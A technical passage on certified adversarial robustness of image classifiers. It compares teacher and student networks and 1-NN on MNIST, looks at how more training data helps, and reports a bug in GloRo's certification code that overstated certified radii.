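The gap between measured and certified accuracy depends strongly on how the model was trained. The teacher resisted attacks on 42.0% of images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each, so the teacher's certified accuracy is listed as about zero. This does not mean that it lacks robustness. The student resisted attacks on fewer images, but the verifier certified nearly all of those. The student's accuracy on unattacked images was about 20 percentage points lower than the teacher's.

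Certified networks also do better than 1-NN on MNIST in L-infinity. At a budget of 0.3, the student network of Melis and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 94.0% on all ten digits. The reported figure for 1-NN at that budget is 79.4%, on the easier task of telling two digits apart.

More data also helps certified networks. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which doubling the training set raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded networks by about 5%. For 1-NN, Pope and colleagues' estimates of intrinsic dimension imply that doubling the data would shorten the typical distance to the nearest neighbour by only about 3% to 5%, which would add little to the margin.

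A network's certificate also depends on the code that computes it. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found errors in the reference code for GloRo, a method for training and certifying Lipschitz-bounded networks. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 budget of 1.58, but attacks within that budget succeeded on more images than the code had left uncertified. A common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large. Methods that approach it from above avoid this error.
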